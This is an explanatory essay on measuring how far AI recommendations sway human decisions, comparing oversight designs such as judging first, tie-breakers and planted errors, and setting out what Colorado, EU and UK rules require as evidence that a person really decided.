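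Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first made no difference overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group, this 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. The trial gives good reason to doubt that judging first protects people from a failing AI, but little reason to think it harms them.

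The physicians who judged first classified heart sounds about as accurately on their own throughout. From the second block onwards, their unaided accuracy was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's answer, so they were giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the software. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

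The radiologists, by contrast, changed their answers after only about 5% of disagreements. They had a median of nine years' experience, while almost half of the heart-sound participants reported none. Writing down an answer probably protects only people who trust that answer. It is also an unreliable remedy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce an AI's influence on assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

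Doctors' first answers can still be useful to the hospital. Suppose doctors working alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers would agree with the AI's in 70% of cases if the AI were right 90% of the time, but in only 25% if it were always wrong. A hospital that tracked the rate of agreement could notice that the AI was failing even if none of its doctors did.

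### Showing more than one option

An AI can also show several acceptable answers instead of one. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), 48 novice analysts considered two research questions, one of which was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. An AI agent had carried out nine defensible analyses of each dataset, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results. On one question they saw only the highest or lowest result, and on the other, three or nine results in a grid showing the choices behind each.

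Seeing alternative analyses reduced the weight of advice participants gave to an extreme result by 0.28, or 0.63 standard deviations. Participants spent 138 more seconds reading per question and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses had slightly more effect than showing three, but there were too few participants to be sure of a difference.

Telling people to think of their own alternatives would probably achieve less. When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the method.

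The grid reduced the influence of a single result, but participants' beliefs moved towards the middle of the AI's results instead. If the agent had picked nine analyses that all leaned the same way, their beliefs would presumably have followed. Showing alternatives therefore replaces some of a proposal's influence with agenda control, the influence that comes from choosing which options people see. An employer could measure this remaining influence by randomising which set of alternatives people see. Two participants also wanted the agent to mark its preferred analysis, which would make the grid a proposal again.

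The study can't show whether people made better decisions, because its questions have no agreed answers. Moving towards the middle of the defensible results seems sensible for someone with no reason to prefer any one of them.

With only two options, the software could make the best case for each and recommend neither. This still isn't neutral, because one option has to come first and one argument may be better written. A hospital could randomise the order of five and seven days and check whether doctors tend to pick whichever the software lists first.

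Coding agents need a different design, because they make many choices that the user never sees. *Sidecar*, a browser panel described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), reads an agent's work as it happens and lists choices that the user's instructions left open. In one example, it flags the formula that an agent building a tool for shared meals has chosen for the number of dishes. It also suggests new directions.

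Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried working with and without this design. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of rose from 4 to 6, and mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Six participants noticed an unwanted choice while the agent was still working, when stopping it wastes less work.

These are mostly self-reports, which are poor evidence of influence. Sidecar is also an AI that influences decisions, and half of the 28 draft instructions that participants moved from the panel to the agent began as its suggestions. One designer found a card about an algorithm irrelevant because she had deliberately left such matters to the agent. Returning every decision to her would have taken up her time without giving her any control she wanted.

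### Leaving the answer blank

An active choice, such as a blank field for the length of an antibiotic course, removes the AI's direct influence on the answer, but people also lose the AI's help when it is right. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with 56% or 57% for people with it. But on the questions where the AI was wrong, people without it scored 49%, compared with 27% for those who had to decide, wait or click before seeing its suggestion.

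A blank field therefore suits choices where the AI's answer is no better than the doctor's, such as choosing between five and seven days when both are defensible. Filling in each field takes a few seconds, so a hospital would want to leave blank only the fields it cares about. Requiring an answer also doesn't guarantee a different one. At the San Francisco hospitals, it left painkiller orders unchanged.

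One compromise is to show the AI's answer only when people press a button. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, tested this with 545 participants across two studies. Participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or what noisy images showed. Some could ask for the AI's answer on a limited number of items, while others received it whenever a program predicted that it would help. On emails, people who asked for the answer followed it 96% of the time, compared with 85% for people who received it unasked. On images, the figures were 93% and 91%, a difference that could be due to chance.

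People presumably ask the AI when they are unsure, so the difference on emails may not mean that asking makes them more likely to accept its proposal. Either way, a button reduces the number of decisions the AI can influence, but not its influence on the decisions where somebody presses it. It changes little if doctors press it for 80% of orders and then nearly always agree.

### Withholding some proposals

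The program in Giacchetta and colleagues' studies estimates how often people err on a given case with and without the AI's answer. It can show the answer only a limited number of times, so it does so only when the expected reduction in errors is large enough. The researchers first tested it on answers that people had already given with and without the AI. On emails, people were right 79% of the time without the AI and 76% with it. Showing the AI's answer for at most 30% of emails, chosen by the program, raised accuracy to about 81%, so the AI influenced fewer decisions and the decisions improved.

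The AI was more helpful on images, where it raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, so withholding it could add little. The best result was 86%, when the program could show the AI on up to 90% of images. New participants were more accurate on images when the program chose when to show the AI than when they requested it themselves (80% against 77%), but not on emails (82% against 83%). An employer would also need to have people decide many cases with and without the AI before the program could learn when to show it.

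Withholding some proposals can also make people follow the rest more often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* gave 455 people a series of personal-finance decisions. One group always received advice from an AI. The other group's AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions, and participants knew that it advised selectively. The 30% of participants who rated their financial skill highest switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time when it advised selectively and 38% when it always advised. For everyone else, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

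If the AI withholds a fraction *h* of its advice, self-rated experts accept about (1 − *h*) × 53 recommendations for every 38 they would accept from an AI that always advises. The two numbers are equal when *h* is about 28%. An employer that withheld a tenth of the proposals to protect its experts' independence would therefore increase the AI's influence on them, assuming they still switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time when it gave one.

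That was an improvement in this experiment, because the AI's advice was always sound and the self-rated experts who received it constantly had started to ignore it. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted the AI's answer 57% of the time early on and 41% later. They also reported more mental effort than those who had a break from the advice. The higher acceptance would suit an employer who wants good decisions, but not one who wants the AI to make fewer of them.

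Another option is to divide the cases between the AI and people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. But showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases, so an employer could hide it and let people decide the uncertain cases alone, with hardly any loss. The AI would still decide all the other cases. If it is confident in 70% of cases, it makes at least 70% of the decisions.

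### Deciding separately and combining the answers

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This design was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten of their datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

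Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given alone, so nobody in these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know the case was disputed and might take more care over it. The method also depends on competent people. It did worse than advice with explanations in a few tests on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely more accurate than chance.

The procedure sounds as if it returns decisions to people, but it probably does the opposite. With two options, it gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, so the AI's answer decides the case whenever the two people would disagree. Berger and colleagues' figures show how often that is:

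- In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the first person disagreed with it. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these.
- In 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it. The second person sided with the AI in 53% of these.

The first person is therefore outvoted in 0.21 × 0.71 + 0.13 × 0.53, or about 22%, of all cases. Since either person could have gone first, the second must be outvoted equally often. So the two people disagree in about 44% of cases, which is the AI's share of the decisions.

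With ordinary advice, people in these datasets switched in about 29% of disagreements. If they would have switched as often in the remaining cases had the AI disagreed there too, the AI's share of the decisions was also 29%. Its share was probably lower, because the cases where the AI agreed with people tend to be easier. Independent answers therefore seem to raise the AI's share by about half or more. They could well reduce it where software shows its proposal at once, as it did for the analysts and the résumé screeners, because the flip rate was 72 points for the analysts and about 81 for the screeners.

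The rule also makes the AI's influence explicit, because the AI has one vote and can't outvote two people who agree. A tired reviewer can't defer to the AI, because she doesn't know its answer, and at least one person has independently chosen every final decision. The rule's weakness is that it keeps counting a bad AI's vote. The rule was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the rule would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to slightly over half. A failure like the one in the heart-sound trial would take the AI's accuracy well below that.

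### Planting errors

Airports have long tested people who review a stream of mostly harmless items, using Threat Image Projection to insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it. At many airports, EU rules require officers who catch too few fakes to retrain and pass a test before they screen luggage again.

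The fakes are also supposed to improve detection. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people catch a smaller fraction of threats when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, because they become more reluctant to report a threat. Planting fakes makes apparent threats more common and gives officers feedback they would otherwise seldom get. Both are good reasons to expect better detection, but Riz à Porta and colleagues did not compare officers who saw fakes with officers who didn't.

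At the European airport they studied, officers caught 88% of the fakes. But 51 officers who rated 600 of the images for realism judged 34% to be visibly artificial or to show an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of fakes placed among loose items in a tray and only 8% of those in bags. An officer who learns to spot badly inserted pictures could score well without getting better at finding guns.

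A council could do the same with its housing AI by planting proposals that are clearly wrong. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends that any executive who relies on human review do this and also set thresholds at which the AI must hand cases over. The software would have to reveal each planted error straight after the officer's decision, so that no family received the wrong answer.

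The benefit of planting errors depends on how many real errors there are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the council adds 40 planted errors. If officers become more alert and catch 80% of errors instead of 60%, they find two more of the real ones. If they also reject 3% of sound proposals instead of 1%, they wrongly reject about 20 more. The council also has to carry out 40 additional reviews and spend time sorting out the false alarms. This may still be worthwhile if a missed error leaves a family homeless and a false alarm means a second look.

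Planting errors in an AI's proposals does little to reduce the AI's share of decisions when several answers are defensible. A doctor who catches every planted ninety-day course of treatment may still approve either five days or seven, depending on which the software proposes.

### Where the two goals conflict

| Design | AI's influence | Quality of decisions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Jump at the flag fell from 24 to 11 points for radiologists | No overall gain in the meal, X-ray or heart-sound tests | An answer from the person in every case |
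| Several analyses | Weight on an extreme result fell by 0.28 | No measure | 138 seconds per question |
| Blank field | No direct influence | Worse if the AI knows more than the person | Loss of the AI's help |
| Proposals only where they should help | Fewer decisions exposed to it | 81% on emails, against 76% when always shown | Trial data to learn from |
| Separate answers and a tie-breaker | Probably higher than with advice after a first answer | 4.45 points better than advice | A second person in 22–49% of cases |
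| Planted errors | Little change between defensible options | Probably better, but lacking a direct test | Extra reviews and false alarms |

Giving decisions back to people doesn't conflict with accuracy when the options are equally good. If the hospital wants doctors to choose between five and seven days, it can leave the field blank. There is also no conflict when the AI makes people's decisions worse, as it did on emails. But when the AI is right more often than its reviewer and she can't tell which of its proposals are wrong, any design that makes her follow it less will tend to produce more mistakes.

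A council might accept some of those mistakes because it believes that housing applicants are entitled to an officer's own judgement, even if software would be right slightly more often. The same choice would be harder to defend to a patient whose doctor missed a heart murmur. The design can also differ between parts of one decision. Software could read the scan, with a second doctor to settle disagreements, while the patient and her doctor choose the treatment from a list with nothing preselected.

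An employer can compare two designs by assigning cases to them at random and swapping one defensible proposal for another under each design. The design with the lower flip rate leaves more decisions to people, and a separate set of cases with known answers shows which design produces fewer mistakes. The comparison requires many decisions. With 1,540 independent decisions under each design, the margin of error is 5 points on each flip rate and about 7 points on the difference between them. A design that reduced the flip rate from 50 points to 45 could easily appear to have had no effect.

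## What evidence do laws require that a person really decided?

Some laws apply only if software influenced a decision, and others only if no person was really involved in it. Both conditions are close to what the AI's share measures, but the laws don't specify how to measure it. They mostly require evidence of a proper review, such as what the reviewer read and whether she had the authority to disagree.

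To compare the tests, imagine an employer whose AI recommends rejecting or interviewing each job applicant. A recruiter sees the recommendation and decides. The employer has also run an experiment in which recruiters judged copies of closed applications, some with the AI's recommendation reversed at random. Because the applications were closed, the experiment couldn't affect who got a job. If recruiters always follow the AI's recommendation, the results might look like this.

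| Per 1,000 applications | AI recommends rejection | AI recommends interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter agrees, and would decide the same if the AI reversed its recommendation | 490 | 110 | 600 |
| Recruiter follows whatever the AI recommends | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Recruiter overrides the AI | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The acceptance rate is 95% and the AI's share is 35%. Recruiters accept 99% of recommended rejections but only 80% of recommended interviews.

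### Colorado presumes influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, loans, public benefits and several other matters. The software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or recommending. This second condition is nearly the definition of the AI's share. It also includes "constraining" a decision, so the law can cover agenda control. Treatment decisions by Colorado hospitals are largely exempt, so the law would not normally cover a drafted antibiotic order, but it would cover a hospital's hiring decisions.

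The Attorney General's rules start from a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text adopted on 19 November. An output such as a score or recommendation is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding:

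- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had enough time to do so
- had the authority and expertise to make her own assessment.

A decision that contradicts the output also counts as evidence. In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, though records of the manager's review would probably rebut it. Records would not rebut it if the manager simply hired the top name on a ranked list.

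An earlier draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), presumed that the software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen its output and the outcome was consistent with it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption, so more accurate software would trigger it more often.

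This is the problem of baseline agreement, and Crenshaw is right about it. The draft would have presumed influence in all 950 cases where the imagined recruiters agreed with the AI, though the outcome depended on the AI in only 350. The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't require agreement. If seeing the recommendation is enough, the presumption covers all 1,000 cases, including the 50 overrides. This wording avoids treating agreement as proof of influence, but it would then leave the employer with more cases to rebut.

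The 35% share makes it hard for the employer to rebut all the cases at once, but it doesn't settle any individual case. Among the 790 applicants whom recruiters rejected on the AI's recommendation, 300 would have got an interview if the AI had recommended one. The employer can't tell which 300, so it needs evidence from each applicant's file.

Notes showing that the recruiter read the work sample would help, but she could give sensible reasons for a choice that depended on the recommendation, like the analysts advised by an AI agent. A judgement recorded before she saw the recommendation would be more convincing, though it would not cover any change she made afterwards. One of the two standards in the August draft listed this kind of record as rebuttal evidence.

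In 40 cases, the AI recommended an interview but the recruiter rejected the applicant, so the AI's recommendation evidently didn't cause those rejections. But those overrides are weak evidence that the recruiter decided independently in the 790 rejections where recruiter and AI agreed. Accepting them as proof for other cases would encourage token overrides, as a quota for overrides would.

An employer that lost the argument would not necessarily have done anything wrong, but it would have to tell applicants about the AI and, within 30 days of a rejection, describe the role the AI played. A rejected applicant could also ask for human review, which the employer must offer where commercially reasonable. The statute requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". According to Staney, the rules also bar AI from assisting in that review.

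These duties may not be enforced immediately. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. According to Staney, the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge's decision, and the adopted rules were not yet final in early December.

The same employer could fall outside California's rules, which take effect on the same day and apply when software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that human involvement prevents this if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test depends on how a recruiter reviews an application, so following the AI in 80% of cases rather than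 35% wouldn't by itself bring the employer under the rules.

### A score that counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent. On a narrow reading, the article would not apply to any decision that a human had signed.

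In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. Under that interpretation, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, since the lender might not be able to give one and the agency would not have to.

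The Court set no threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score, but it relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That finding is an acceptance rate for negative proposals, so it doesn't correct for baseline agreement.

For the imagined employer, the damaging figure is therefore the 99% acceptance of recommended rejections, which the overall 95% partly hides. The employer could reply that when the AI reversed those 800 recommendations in its experiment, recruiters still rejected 490 of the applicants, so much of the agreement came from weak applications. But the reversal changed 300 decisions, and a court could reasonably conclude that recruiters who follow the AI in 38% of these cases draw strongly on it. The company that produces the recommendations might then itself be making automated decisions, even though it never hires anyone.

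### Awareness of automation bias

The EU's AI Act addresses deference more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Hiring software is likely to be high-risk under the EU AI Act, according to *Algorithmic Bosses*, slides from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Employers that use such software must provide human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring, to December 2027 at the latest, so an employer should check which date now applies.

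Awareness is a weak standard on its own. People warned before writing essays with a biased AI still moved towards its opinions. The imagined employer could train every recruiter about automation bias and still have an AI share of 35%.

Neither of its headline figures shows whether it complies with Article 14, which sets no limit on either. The experiment is still useful because it tests whether recruiters use their power to override. They overrode 60% of the reversed recommendations, which is better evidence of working oversight than a training certificate.

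### Meaningful involvement in the UK

UK law also treats automated decisions separately. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. ADM stands for automated decision-making.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who receives each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. A successful candidate may have had a proper human decision, because the manager weighed up that candidate's answers.

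This makes an average across all applicants unhelpful. The imagined employer's recruiters accept 99% of the AI's proposed rejections and 80% of its proposed interviews. That pattern could arise if recruiters read the promising applications and skimmed the rest, or if the AI were better at recognising weak applicants than strong ones.

The experiment can help separate these explanations only if the employer looks at the relevant half of it. Suppose a recruiter reads only the applications that the AI recommends for interview. If the AI switches its recommendation from rejection to interview, she reads the application and may reject it on its merits. The 490 applicants whom recruiters rejected under either recommendation therefore don't show that anybody reads the applications that the AI recommends rejecting.

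The reversed interview recommendations are more informative. Recruiters normally interviewed 160 of the 200 applicants the AI recommended. When the AI instead recommended rejecting these 160, recruiters still interviewed 110. They couldn't have picked out so many good applicants without looking at recommended rejections fairly carefully. This figure would help the employer most under the UK test, provided recruiters took as much care with real applications as with the test files. The 50 good applicants they rejected would weaken the employer's case.

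The UK test and the AI's share measure different things. Under the ICO's approach, a recruiter who rejects a hopeless application after a glance has left the decision to the software, even though reading it wouldn't have changed the result. If she reads a borderline application carefully and the AI's recommendation changes the result, the decision has meaningful human involvement but also counts towards the AI's share. Records of what she opened and for how long are more relevant to the UK test than the AI's share is, though the EDPS's examples show why no single minimum reading time would work.

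An automated rejection is still automated even if a human review is offered afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement while a decision is being made from human intervention after a solely automated decision. Neither can be a token step, and the later reviewer must be able to influence the result.

### Is it safer not to measure?

An employer that suspects its AI makes a large share of the decisions may prefer not to measure that share. Colorado's presumption weakens this incentive because it applies whether or not anybody measured. By not measuring, the employer would only lose evidence that might rebut the presumption. For example, if the share turned out to be 2%, the employer would have a good argument that the recommendations hardly matter.

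A measured share of 35% could be used against the employer. Colorado's Attorney General must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, but doesn't have to if the company violated the law knowingly. An employer that had measured this share and still told applicants nothing would find it hard to claim that it didn't know its AI influenced decisions. An employer that plans to deny that the law covers it therefore has a reason not to measure. One that accepts the law's duties has much less to lose, and the measurement would help it describe the AI's role honestly to rejected applicants.

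The employer's interests could also reverse in a discrimination case. Colorado's law holds the developer and the employer responsible in proportion to their fault, and makes the developer liable only if its software materially influenced the decision. An employer that wanted the AI's share of decisions to be low when arguing that the law didn't apply might now want it to be high, to show that the software caused the harm. A high share wouldn't necessarily shift the blame to the developer, because the employer may be at fault for letting recruiters approve whatever they saw.

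In the EU and UK, an unfavourable result could also help an applicant show that recruiters deferred to the software. Regulators could give employers less reason to avoid testing by treating a competent test as evidence of good oversight even when the result is bad, as long as the employer acts on it. They could also ask for the test. An employer that must already keep logs could reverse the recommendation on a few hundred closed applications each year and report the results separately for rejections and interviews.
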